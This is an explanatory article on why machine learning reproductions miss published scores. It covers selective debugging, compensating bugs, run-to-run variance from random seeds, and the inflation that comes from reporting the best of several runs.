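# Selective debugging and stopping rules when a machine learning reproduction misses the published number

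## Why a first attempt to reproduce a result often misses

A reproduction is an attempt by other people, or by an AI agent, to obtain a paper's reported result by running or rebuilding its method. The target is the published number they compare theirs with. Misses are common even when the authors' code is available. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had five people rerun each of 1,463 results from 36 papers at ICML, one of machine learning's main conferences. For 70.3% of the results, the published score was compatible with what the five obtained. For another 12.5%, the code ran but the numbers disagreed. Most of the rest could not be run because of missing files or broken code.

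Someone whose result doesn't match the published number will usually look for bugs, change some settings or rerun the program with different random seeds, then stop when the numbers agree. How strongly that agreement supports the published result depends on why the first number differed.

### Where the number in the table comes from

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a model that sorts photographs by the animal in them, a training algorithm compares the model's label for a photograph with the right answer, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. This happens many thousands of times.

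Chance affects training at several points. The weights start at random values, and the photographs arrive in a random order. Some training methods also switch off random parts of the model. The computer derives all these random choices from a starting number, the seed. A run with the same seed, code, hardware and software should in principle give exactly the same result, but a new seed gives a slightly different model and score. In *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2023) count this kind of randomness among 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions, and they warn that a single lucky or unlucky run can change a finding.

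Researchers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights shift at each step. To choose them, researchers train several versions of the model and compare them on a validation set, a collection of photographs kept out of training. The best version's validation score tends to be too high, because with enough versions, one will do well partly by luck. So researchers also hold back a test set and run the chosen model on it at the end. The percentage of test photographs that the model labels correctly is its accuracy, which goes into the paper's table.

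The published number shows very little of the process that produced it. It might come from a single run or an average of ten. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) point out in *Position* that not all authors average over several runs or report the spread.

### Rerunning the code and rebuilding the method

One way to reproduce a result is to download the authors' code and run it. Another is to read the paper and write the program again. The difference in difficulty is large. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, sorted 100 papers by what their authors had released and gave four AI agents one attempt at each. Where code, data and trained weights were all available, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. Where the weights were missing, so that the agent had to train the model itself, the best rate was 27%, and where there was no code it was 15%. (They left out Claude, GPT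 and Gemini because of cost, so these rates are no guide to what the strongest agents can do.)

People working by hand see a similar drop, though the sample is small. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of 22 highly cited studies. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven that came with code and data, and five of the fifteen that came with data alone.

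Rerunning is easier but tests less. If the authors' program contains a bug that raises the score, a rerun will raise it again. A program written from scratch may well not contain the same bug, and *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) gives this as an argument for rebuilding. The code may also not match the paper. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent audit 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, another of the main conferences. The agent retrieved code for 87 of them and flagged 609 discrepancies in those papers, mostly incomplete code and mismatches between the written method and the program. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% to be incorrect. So a rerun can return the published figure exactly even when the method, implemented as the paper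 describes it, would score differently.

### Raff's 255 papers

Edward Raff, who had spent years implementing published algorithms, many of them for his own software library, was the first to measure how often such attempts succeed. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reviewed 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 that he had tried to implement without the authors' code. He counted 162 (63.5%) as reproduced.

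His standard for success was fairly loose. His own code had to confirm at least 75% of a paper's claims. If a paper claimed a speed-up in orders of magnitude, he accepted the same order of magnitude, so a program that ran 300 times faster was enough when the paper claimed 700. If a paper ranked a new algorithm against older ones, he wanted at least 90% of the new algorithm's rankings to match. As a last resort, he accepted results that were within 10% of the reported numbers or beat them.

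Raff excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he had reproduced its results, because he thought seeing the code would bias him. Code contains choices that the paper leaves out. Someone who has read it can copy those choices without noticing, and a successful reproduction then no longer shows that the paper was sufficient. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an account of the study for a wider audience in The Gradient, he gave another reason for caution, which is that the authors' code may have bugs that improve the results.

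Raff did not record at the time why each failure happened. Looking back, he blamed unclear notation, missing steps, missing hyperparameters and formulas he had to derive himself. He had rarely suspected that a paper's results were false. His correspondence is consistent with this explanation. He emailed authors with questions about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. He allows that a reply may also have motivated him to keep going.

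Raff made all 255 attempts himself, and people disagree about whether that makes his success rate too low or too high. He calls it a lower bound because he thinks specialists would have succeeded in some areas where he failed. Gundersen and colleagues think it is probably too high, because he chose papers relevant to his library and experience with one method would have helped him with the next. His success rate did not change significantly with the year of the attempt, which is some evidence against the point about experience. A bigger limitation for the present question is that the 26 features Raff recorded do not include how many versions of a program he tried before one worked, although he suggests that time to success would be a better measure than a yes or no.

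### Four explanations for a miss

In a hypothetical example, a paper reports an accuracy of 85.0%. Someone rebuilds the method from the text, trains it once and gets 83.6%. When only the seed changes, the method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so about two thirds of runs land within half a point of the average. The reproducer accepts any score within 0.3 points of 85.0% (the tolerance) as a match, and 83.6% is well outside that range.

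A first attempt may miss the published result because of an error in the reproduction, a detail missing from the paper, chance, or a published number that is itself wrong or lucky.

A first attempt can miss because the reproducer made a mistake. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, report that the organizers of a large effort to reproduce ICML 2026 papers had to withdraw a claim that one paper's result was incorrect, because the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units. Many faults give no warning. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 7,553 problems that users had reported with the released code of 1,149 papers, and more than half were wrong setups that did not crash. In these cases the program finishes and prints a score, which may be the only sign of the problem.

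A reproducer can also follow a paper's text exactly and still run a different experiment. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes a case from research on detecting AI-generated images. Users of one paper's code could not match its published figures, and discovered only after several rounds of discussion that their dataset preprocessing differed from the original. Once they added the missing operations, their results matched.

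The gap can arise by chance, without anyone making a mistake. The 85.0 may have come from a good seed and the 83.6 from a poor one. This overlaps with the last explanation when the authors had several runs and published the best.

Hicsonmez and colleagues list some of the ways published numbers end up wrong. Authors look at the test set to decide when to stop training, or they let test data into the training itself. They also pick the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from several training attempts, which Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest may explain some results that nobody manages to reproduce. Published numbers can be wrong without any dishonesty. According to *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), researchers usually correct errors that make performance worse, but often miss errors that make it look better and publish the results. If that holds for machine learning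 generally, published scores will tend to be too high, and an honest reproduction will tend to come in below them. Raff's impression that false results are rare is some evidence that the problem is limited, but he deliberately didn't look at the authors' code, where such bugs would be.

### Reading a gap of 1.4 points

Wang and colleagues write the score from a reproduction as

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon$$

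Here $\mu$ is the average score that the intended experiment would give over many faithful runs, $D$ is the shift that comes from doing something different from the intended experiment, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation from run to run. They treat the published score as one observation, which may differ from $\mu$. The same form works for the published score $P$, with a shift $D_P$ and a random part $\varepsilon_P$ of its own. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

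$$P - Y = (D_P - D) + (\varepsilon_P - \varepsilon)$$

In the example, the left side of the equation is 1.4 and the right side has four unknowns. One equation can't determine all four, so any of the following would fit.

| Explanation | What happened | True average of the intended method |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the reproduction | A bug costs the reproduction 1.4 points | 85.0 |
| Detail missing from the paper | The authors used a preprocessing step worth 1.4 points and did not mention it | 85.0 |
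| Chance | The published run came out 0.7 high and the reproduction 0.7 low | 84.3 |
| Published number wrong | The authors picked a checkpoint by its test score, which added 1.4 points | 83.6 |

The two observed numbers are the same in every row, but the right response differs. If the authors picked their checkpoint on the test set, the reproduction was already correct, and any change that moves its result to 85.0 makes it worse.

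The size of the gap gives some indication of whether chance alone could explain it. If both figures come from single runs, two faithful runs will differ by 1.4 points or more about one time in twenty, so luck alone is a somewhat unlikely explanation here, and a gap of 5 points would rule it out. Size is much less useful for telling the other explanations apart, since a bug, a missing step or a flawed test can each lower or raise the score by almost any amount. Causes can also combine, and a small bug plus ordinary bad luck would be enough to produce this gap.

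In 76 of Salunkhe and colleagues' 400 runs, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. They say they cannot separate agent error from seed and hardware variance in those cases. Repeating a run reduces the effect of chance but does not remove a persistent shift. Wang and colleagues assigned five people to each result and cross-checked their setups, so one person's mistake is unlikely to explain the 12.5% that disagreed. But all five started from the same released code, and a bug in it that they all missed would have shifted their scores together.

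Whether 83.6 counts as a miss depends on the rule. It easily passes Raff's 10% rule. Wang and colleagues accept a published score that falls inside a 95% prediction interval around their five reruns. If five reruns averaged 83.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval would extend to about 85.1 and include the 85.0 target. The 0.3-point tolerance is much stricter. With the same standard deviation across seeds, a single flawless run would fail it slightly more often than not, even if the method's true average were exactly 85.0.

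The reproducer doesn't know why their result missed the published number. They fix a bug, guess a hyperparameter the paper doesn't give, and try a few more seeds. Eventually one version scores within 0.3 points of the published 85.0, and they stop. What does a match after so many changes show about the published number?

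## Searching for bugs only when the number is wrong

When a reproduction misses the published number, most people check the code first. The reproducer gets 83.6, concludes that the program probably contains a mistake, and reads it until they find one. If the first run had given 85.1, they would probably have reported a successful reproduction and left any mistakes in the program.

This is selective debugging, which means searching for errors harder when a result misses the target than when it matches. Stated as a probability, the condition is

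$$\Pr(\text{find the bug} \mid \text{bug, miss}) > \Pr(\text{find the bug} \mid \text{bug, match})$$

The same bug is more likely to go unfixed when the program's score looks right. This can happen even if the reproducer is honest, every error they find is real, and every repair is correct.

People who look for bugs only when the score misses the target often keep fixes that bring it closer and doubt or undo fixes that move it away. They also often stop searching once the score matches. Someone can have one of these habits without the others. For example, a reproducer might start looking only because of a miss, but then read the whole program and keep every real correction, whatever it does to the score. They would probably end up with a better program than someone who stops at the first match.

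Cook argues in *Buggy code is biased code* that programmers are more likely to notice and fix bugs that give unwanted results, while bugs that give expected results tend to stay. In *Error detection bias in research*, the pseudonymous researcher neq1 describes several times in their career when they rechecked analysis code because the output was not what they expected, and sometimes found an error. In one of neq1's scenarios, the truth is surprising, but a bug happens to move the estimate back to where everyone expected it, so the researcher checks the code only casually.

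### A program with two bugs

To see how this goes wrong in the running example, suppose a correct implementation of the method scores 83.6%, so the published 85.0% is too high. We ignore variation between seeds for now, so each version of the program has exactly one score.

The reproducer's program has two bugs. Bug A prepares the photographs incorrectly, which lowers the score by 1.3 points. Bug B lets some test photographs into the training data, so the model trains on some of the test answers, which raises the score by 1.3 points. The two effects cancel, so the first run scores 83.6.

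| Bugs still in the program | Accuracy | Distance from 85.0 | Within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 83.6 | 1.4 | No |
| B only | 84.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| A only | 82.3 | 2.7 | No |
| Neither | 83.6 | 1.4 | No |

Only the version with test data in its training set matches the published number. The correct program and the program with both bugs miss it by the same amount, so the reproducer can't tell from the score which one they have.

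If the reproducer finds and fixes bug A first, the score rises to 84.9, and they stop and report a match. They were right to fix bug A, but bug B remains in the code.

If they find bug B first, the score drops to 82.3, further from the target than the original score, so they keep searching. If they then find bug A, the program is correct and scores 83.6, but this still counts as a miss, so they keep looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

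The outcome is worse if they also judge fixes by the score. They remove the leaked photographs, see the accuracy fall to 82.3, decide they must have misunderstood how the authors divided the data, and put the photographs back. Later they find bug A and get 84.9. With this habit, they reach the same false match whichever bug they find first.

Bugs A and B are compensating errors, mistakes whose effects cancel so that the final number looks right. In the first run they cancel each other, and the reproducer gets the method's true score by accident. Once bug A is fixed, the leak instead cancels whatever made the published number too high. Without the random terms, the gap from the previous section is $D_P - D$, the shift in the published score minus the shift in the reproduction. In the first run $D_P$ is 1.4 and $D$ is 0. After the fix $D$ is 1.3, and the gap shrinks to 0.1. A small gap means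 the two shifts are about equal, but they need not be zero. The authors may even have leaked test data themselves, in which case the reproduction repeats their mistake.

A correct fix can move the score further from the published number, because removing one of two offsetting errors exposes the full effect of the other. A drop in the score after a fix is therefore poor evidence that the fix was wrong.

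Software testers have met a version of this problem. They can check how good a set of tests is by inserting small faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch. Easterbrook (2009), in *SE for Computational Science Workshop*, reports a talk in which Daniel Hook, who studied faults in scientific code, explained that this method works badly for such code. Scientists usually accept any output that is close enough to what they expect, and the faulty program's output may be closer than the original's.

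Real bugs rarely cancel to a tenth of a point, as they do in the example, but they don't have to. Any leak worth between 1.1 and 1.7 points would have given a match once bug A was fixed. A commenter on neq1's post objects that there are far more wrong answers than right ones, so wrong code is unlikely to land near the expected answer. This is a good argument about bugs that produce nonsense but, as the commenter concedes, a much weaker one about bugs that shift a score by a point or two. The commenter adds that when a program has many small bugs pushing in both directions, a person can steer the result by fixing only those that push it the "wrong" way.

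Searching for bugs only when the number is wrong biases the result toward the published number, whether that means a higher or lower score. If the first run had scored 86.4, the reproducer would have looked for leaks and other mistakes that inflate a score, and a bug like A would have been more likely to remain. In original research, the bias is usually upward because authors mostly want a higher number. Richard Feynman thought a bias similar to the reproducer's had affected physicists who remeasured the electron's charge after Robert Millikan.

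### When it makes sense to search harder after a miss

A reproducer could reply that they search after a miss because a miss is evidence of a bug. Some invented figures show how strong this reply is.

Suppose half of all first attempts contain a bug, and the published number is right. A program without a bug matches it 80% of the time, and a program with a bug matches it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bug after a miss is

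$$\Pr(\text{bug} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

After a match, the same calculation gives 0.2. A miss is four times as probable with a bug as without one, a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone with limited debugging hours should therefore spend more of them on the programs that miss the published number.

Now suppose the published number is wrong. A program without a bug matches it only 10% of the time. A program with a bug still matches 20% of the time, because some bugs happen to push the score toward the wrong number. This is what 100 first attempts would look like in each case:

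| | Match, no bug | Match, bug | Miss, no bug | Miss, bug | Chance of a bug after a match | Chance of a bug after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published number right | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 80% |
| Published number wrong | 5 | 10 | 45 | 40 | 67% | 47% |

When the published number is wrong, a match is more suspicious than a miss. Two thirds of the matching programs contain a bug, compared with slightly less than half of those that miss. A reproducer who checks only the misses will search 45 correct programs for bugs and skip the 10 that matched the wrong number because of a bug.

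The reproducer doesn't know which row they are in. Let $q$ be the probability they give to the published number being right. A program without a bug then matches with probability

$$0.8q + 0.1(1 - q) = 0.1 + 0.7q$$

A miss is evidence of a bug as long as the match rate without a bug is higher than 0.2, the match rate with one. That is true whenever $q$ is above one seventh, or about 14%. The exact threshold depends on the invented match rates, but it is low, and most people trust published papers more than that. When Wang and colleagues reran released code, about 70% of published scores were compatible with the new ones. So the reproducer is ordinarily right to search harder after a miss.

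Searching for bugs is still sensible after a match. If $q$ is 50%, the probability of a bug is 59% after a miss and 31% after a match, so a reproducer who never checks matching programs would leave bugs in nearly a third of them.

Someone who only wants a working program, perhaps to build on the method, can assume the paper is right and use the published score as a debugging aid. This is a problem when the goal is to test the paper, because it assumes what the reproduction is supposed to check. The published number determines which programs are distrusted, and the eventual match is then counted as support for that number. This does little harm when the paper is right. The harm falls mostly on cases where the paper is wrong, which a reproduction is meant to find.

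The reply also applies only to deciding when to search for bugs. It doesn't justify putting the leaked photographs back, because training on test data is a mistake whatever the score. The 20% figure doesn't apply to a program that someone altered until it matched the published number, because each change gives a program with a bug another chance to match.

### Evidence that people check less when a result looks right

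The most direct test comes from economics. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment run within a World Bank recruitment process. Applicants for research jobs read about six real trials of similar teaching programmes, all with positive effects, and most predicted a positive effect of about the same size in an imaginary trial. They then analysed data from the imaginary trial.

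In the test-score column, the number 99 stood for a missing score, as the accompanying data dictionary explained. An applicant who treated the 99s as real scores would get a wrong estimate. Ferman and Finamor randomised whether this mistake produced an effect of about +0.15 standard deviations, in line with expectations, or about −0.16. The correct estimate was close to zero in both cases.

Among applicants who had shown that they could run a regression, 7.8% caught the mistake when it gave the expected result, and about one percentage point more caught it when it gave the unexpected one. That comparison was planned in advance, and the difference was well within what chance could produce. The applicants then did a second question with the signs swapped, which gave a more precise estimate of the same effect. Combining the two estimates gives an increase of 1.41 percentage points, or 18% of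 the baseline (two-sided p = 0.051).

This evidence is only suggestive, especially since Ferman and Finamor thought of the more precise comparison after running the experiment. More than nine in ten of these applicants missed the mistake on the first question even when they got the unexpected result that the programme appeared to harm the pupils. A reproducer with an exact target and several weeks would presumably look harder, but the experiment doesn't test that. Applicants with better scores on the earlier questions caught the mistake more often overall, but the estimated effect of an unexpected result was, if anything, larger for them.

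In *Coding error postmortem*, Poldrack, Hagen and Bissett (2020) describe an error in their own psychology laboratory's code. It affected a paper they had posted online criticising the design of a task in a large study of children's development. Their code selected the wrong trials when it converted the raw data, which inflated one of their measures in the direction they expected. A colleague had reviewed the main analysis script but not the conversion script. The team responsible for the task found the error after going through the code in detail. Poldrack and his colleagues blame time pressure and the incomplete review. They also suggest that "bug-hacking" may have played a part, meaning that researchers are more likely to find bugs that produce results against their hypothesis. One case can't establish that this was the cause, but it illustrates how useful it can be to have the code read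 by someone who doesn't want the result to hold up.

Laboratory scientists also tend to suspect the procedure when a result surprises them. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) studied how researchers in three molecular biology laboratories discussed 165 experiments. According to an account quoted in *Worries grow about repeatability of scientific studies* (2015), the researchers blamed 88% of the unexpected results on how the experiment was carried out rather than on their theories. They may often have been right, since a surprising result can be good evidence of a mistake when the expectation behind it is sound, as the figures above show.

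### How scientists test their software

Research on scientific software helps explain why researchers rely so heavily on a program's output when deciding whether to look for bugs. Testing a program properly requires some way of knowing what it should produce, which software engineers call an oracle. Scientists often don't have one, because they wrote the program to find out something they didn't know.

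Hook and Kelly (2009), in *Testing for Trustworthiness in Scientific Software*, say that scientists use experience to judge whether their software seems trustworthy and do not establish that it is correct. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies and found that scientists tend to treat the code and the scientific model it implements as one thing. Scientists run the program to see whether the model is good and rarely test the code systematically for mistakes. Kanewala and Bieman also note that a scientist's judgement of the output may not be objective.

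These studies describe conditions in which scientists would easily end up testing their code only when the output surprises them, though they don't show that this happens. In *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*, Kelly, Gray and Shao say that scientists usually assume a coding mistake will be obvious once the whole program runs. Anyone who believes this will take a plausible output as a sign that the code is fine.

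Kelly, Gray and Shao give several examples of mistakes that were not obvious. Nine companies wrote software from the same algorithm and got nine significantly different answers, mostly because of coding mistakes such as off-by-one errors. A mistake in a program for analysing molecular structures led to the retraction of five journal papers. In other cases, researchers saw that the output was wrong and looked for the reason, but didn't notice the mistake in the code. They altered the scientific model instead, which added a second error that compensated for the first.

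The published score gives someone reproducing a machine learning paper an expected answer, which most of these scientists lack, but it is a limited check. Kelly, Gray and Shao count a test as successful only if the mistake changes the output by enough for the tester to notice, and they confirm Hook's earlier finding that tests detect fewer mistakes as the tolerance grows. With a tolerance of 0.3 points, a bug that lowers the score by 0.2 would go unnoticed even if the published number were exactly right. Tightening the tolerance would catch more bugs of this kind, but it would not help if the published score were itself wrong.

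### Accounts from reinforcement learning

Some of the most detailed first-hand accounts of debugging a reproduction come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Results vary a lot from run to run, and the programs have many parts that can go wrong without causing a crash.

*OpenAI Baselines: DQN* (OpenAI, 2017) describes an internal effort to reproduce published algorithms with performance on par with the published results. Of the ten popular reimplementations by other people that the post looks at, six had contained subtle bugs that a user found and the author confirmed. Some were mild, such as ignoring part of the training signal on some examples. More serious ones made the program report scores above the true result. Ten programs are too few to give a reliable rate, and popular ones probably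 get more scrutiny than most. But the sample shows that bugs in reproductions can raise a score as well as lower it.

OpenAI's program played the video game Seaquest badly, so the team looked at the images it was receiving and found that their conversion to greyscale had erased the fish. The low score was a good reason to check, but they would have had no such reason if the conversion error had not affected the score.

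The post advises fixing bugs before adjusting hyperparameters. If a program still has bugs, its developers are likely to choose settings that make up for them. Those settings are then a second error that offsets the first, and because they look like an ordinary choice, a later reader has little reason to suspect them. The team had found that one setting, which controls how quickly the program shifts from random exploration to using what it has learned, had a huge effect on performance, so adjusting it could easily have made up for a bug.

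People found most of the bugs in the post by reading the code several times and thinking about what could go wrong in each line. That kind of search would work just as well on a program that matched the published number. The post says that even experienced researchers underestimate how many passes they need, which suggests that few people would make that many without a bad result.

Matthew Rahtz spent about eight months reproducing a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind on training a program from human feedback. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), he describes debugging as gathering evidence, forming hypotheses, trying the most likely fix, and repeating "until the problem goes away". This is a reasonable stopping rule when a program won't learn at all, but when the problem is a gap of 1.4 points from a published score, it means debugging stops once the score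 matches.

Two of the incidents he reports look a lot like the two-bug example. In one, his training runs failed for a couple of months because he had not scaled some of the data correctly. Before he knew this, he noticed that the program worked much better if he gave it the difference between successive video frames. He was tempted to keep the change and move on, but he couldn't see why it should help so much in such a simple setting. He kept looking and realised that subtracting one frame from the next removed the background, which pointed him to the scaling problem. If he had stopped when performance improved, he would have had a working program with the original bug still in it and an extra step to compensate.

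The other incident happened during a final clean-up of the code, when nothing in particular was wrong. Rahtz found a mistake in how he used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model. His program compared pairs of video clips and should have switched off the same parts for both clips, but didn't. When he corrected this, training stopped working completely, although the corrected part of the model seemed to predict as accurately as before. He doesn't explain why. Someone who judged fixes by the final score would have put the mistake back.

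Rahtz and the OpenAI team are unusually open about their mistakes, and both set out to teach others, so their accounts probably include more careful behaviour than is typical. The accounts also can't include bugs they never found.

There seems to be no study that measures whether the bugs left in machine learning reproductions tend to push scores toward the published number. The claim that they do rests on the reasoning above, one experiment with a borderline result in another field, and accounts like these. The effect would be hard to measure from finished work. John Ioannidis, a statistician quoted in *How Scientists Fool Themselves*, considers it impossible to document how often researchers fool themselves when they analyse data. It would be easier to run an experiment in which many people get the same faulty training program, half are told that the published accuracy was 83.6% and half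 that it was 85.0%, and researchers compare which bugs each group finds.

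## How far a new random seed can move a result

A reproducer who can't find another bug can always change the seed and run the program again. The change takes one line of code, and nobody can say in advance that the new seed is worse than the old one. In the running example, the score must rise by at least 1.1 points to count as a match. Whether a new seed can raise it that much depends on how much scores vary between runs, which researchers have measured for many kinds of model.

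### What the seed controls

Besides the starting weights, the data order and dropout, the seed often determines how the program crops or flips photographs to add variety.

Any one source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the data order, can produce most of the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, for small language models, the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce) had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can make two runs disagree as much as any other pair, although this depended on how long training lasted. So a reproducer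 who copies most but not all of the original random choices will probably see about as much variation as with a new seed.

Fixing the seed makes a program repeatable, though not perfectly. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) notes that the widely used library TensorFlow has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors.

A repeatable result can still be unusual. Suppose the authors used seed 42 and got 85.0, while the average over all seeds is 83.6. Anyone who reruns their code with seed 42 on similar equipment should get 85.0 again. Someone who rewrites the code from scratch will get about 83.6, even with seed 42, because different code will usually produce different starting weights from the same seed.

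### Reinforcement learning and image classification

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings but a different seed each time, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds varied. This shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but a single split of ten runs can't show how often they do.

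Image classification results vary less between seeds. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small model with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but the worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. Picard notes that people in the field would widely consider a difference of that size significant. The standard deviation was still 0.20 points across 500 longer training runs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points over 50 seeds. That figure is probably too low for models trained from scratch, since all of Picard's ImageNet runs with a given model started from the same pretrained weights.

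*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured each source of variation separately on five tasks, changing it 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data had the largest effect. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half that variance, about the same as changing the data order. Reusing the original split into training and test data therefore removes the largest source of variation, and a reproducer who has to make a new split should expect a wider spread than seeds alone would give. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on these tasks.

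### What a lucky seed is lucky about

When a seed scores a point above average, the model may be better, or it may be no better than average and happen to suit the test photographs. Jordan tested this by training 60,000 models on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and splitting the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. After full training, the quarter of models that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The best model on the first half was not above average on the second.

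Jordan found that the models' errors on different photographs were almost independent, as if each photograph were a coin with its own bias. If a share $p_i$ of all runs gets photograph $i$ wrong, and there are $n$ photographs, then independence gives

$$\text{variance of accuracy} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. For a given average accuracy, the sum is largest when all photographs are equally hard, so a method that averages 85% on 10,000 photographs can't have a standard deviation above 0.36 points if its errors are independent. The 0.5 points in the running example would require a test set of about 5,000 photographs or fewer, or runs that differ in quality.

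Jordan found real differences in quality between runs when training was short, when the test data differed in kind from the training data, and when fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a new task) was unstable, as with the language model BERT-large. Runs of the smaller BERT-base differed little in real quality.

### Language models and agents

In newer measurements on language models, the effect of the seed varies widely by task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 points on a task about duplicate questions and 18.22 points on one version of a task about whether one sentence follows from another. (They call these figures variances, but their formula gives standard deviations.) The average on the second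 task was 69.6%, so the wide spread suggests that some runs barely learned it.

A score can also stay steady across seeds while individual answers change. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, yet two models trained with different seeds disagreed on about 5% of the answers, with most of the differences cancelling out in the score.

Work from 2026 gives a similarly mixed picture:

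| Source | What varied | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) | Training a 3-billion-weight model from scratch, three seeds | Averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across many tasks |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) | Further training of a 4-billion-weight model by AI agents, three seeds | Standard deviations mostly 1 to 3 points, up to 6.9 |
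| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) | Fine-tuning, only the seed changed | Roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions |

Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the exact figures in the first two rows aren't very reliable. The third row contrasts with Jordan's image classifiers, where the limited test set explained nearly all the variation. Averaging over many tasks is probably partly why the first row is so stable. A reproducer has to measure the standard deviation for the experiment at hand and can't use one from another kind of experiment.

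Scores can vary without any new training. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested AI agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them take actions, such as running commands. They ran agents built from three models on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each of twelve configurations, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8.

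Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences still changed occasional words, usually within the first 1% of an attempt, and the attempts then diverged. In one case, two attempts at the same task were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of each agent.

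### The best of several runs

All these figures describe what happens when someone changes the seed and reports whatever comes out. Someone who tries several seeds and keeps the best will get a higher number. If scores follow a normal distribution with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $k$ runs is

$$E[\text{best of } k] = \mu + e_k\,\sigma$$

where $e_k$ depends only on the number of runs. It grows quickly at first and then very slowly, because each further record is harder to beat.

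The formula agrees well with experiment. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) used 1,965 datasets to measure how much the score rises when people report the best seed instead of the average. The scores are AUCs, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The table compares the measured gains for random forests, whose training depends on the seed, with the formula's values.

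| Runs ($k$) | $e_k$ | Expected best in the example (average 83.6, standard deviation 0.5) | Gain in AUC measured by Roth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 84.2 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 84.4 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 84.6 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.7 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 84.9 | 0.026 |

The measured gains are close to 0.0105 times $e_k$ in every row. The formula also fits Picard's results. It gives 90.9% for the best of 10,000 seeds, and the actual best was 90.83%.

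Roth measured a gain of exactly zero for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives the same model whatever the seed. The gain also shrinks as datasets grow. In a separate experiment, choosing the best of ten seeds added 0.137 with 50 rows of data and 0.005 with 10,000, though the largest sizes came from a different selection of datasets.

Even a small spread is enough to create a false improvement. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) studied training methods that add noise to protect the people whose data a model learns from. They trained the same image classifier with 500 seeds, with and without this noise, and then simulated a dishonest researcher who compares a method with itself. The researcher draws ten of the 500 runs, presents the best three as a new method, and compares them with three runs drawn at random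 as the old method.

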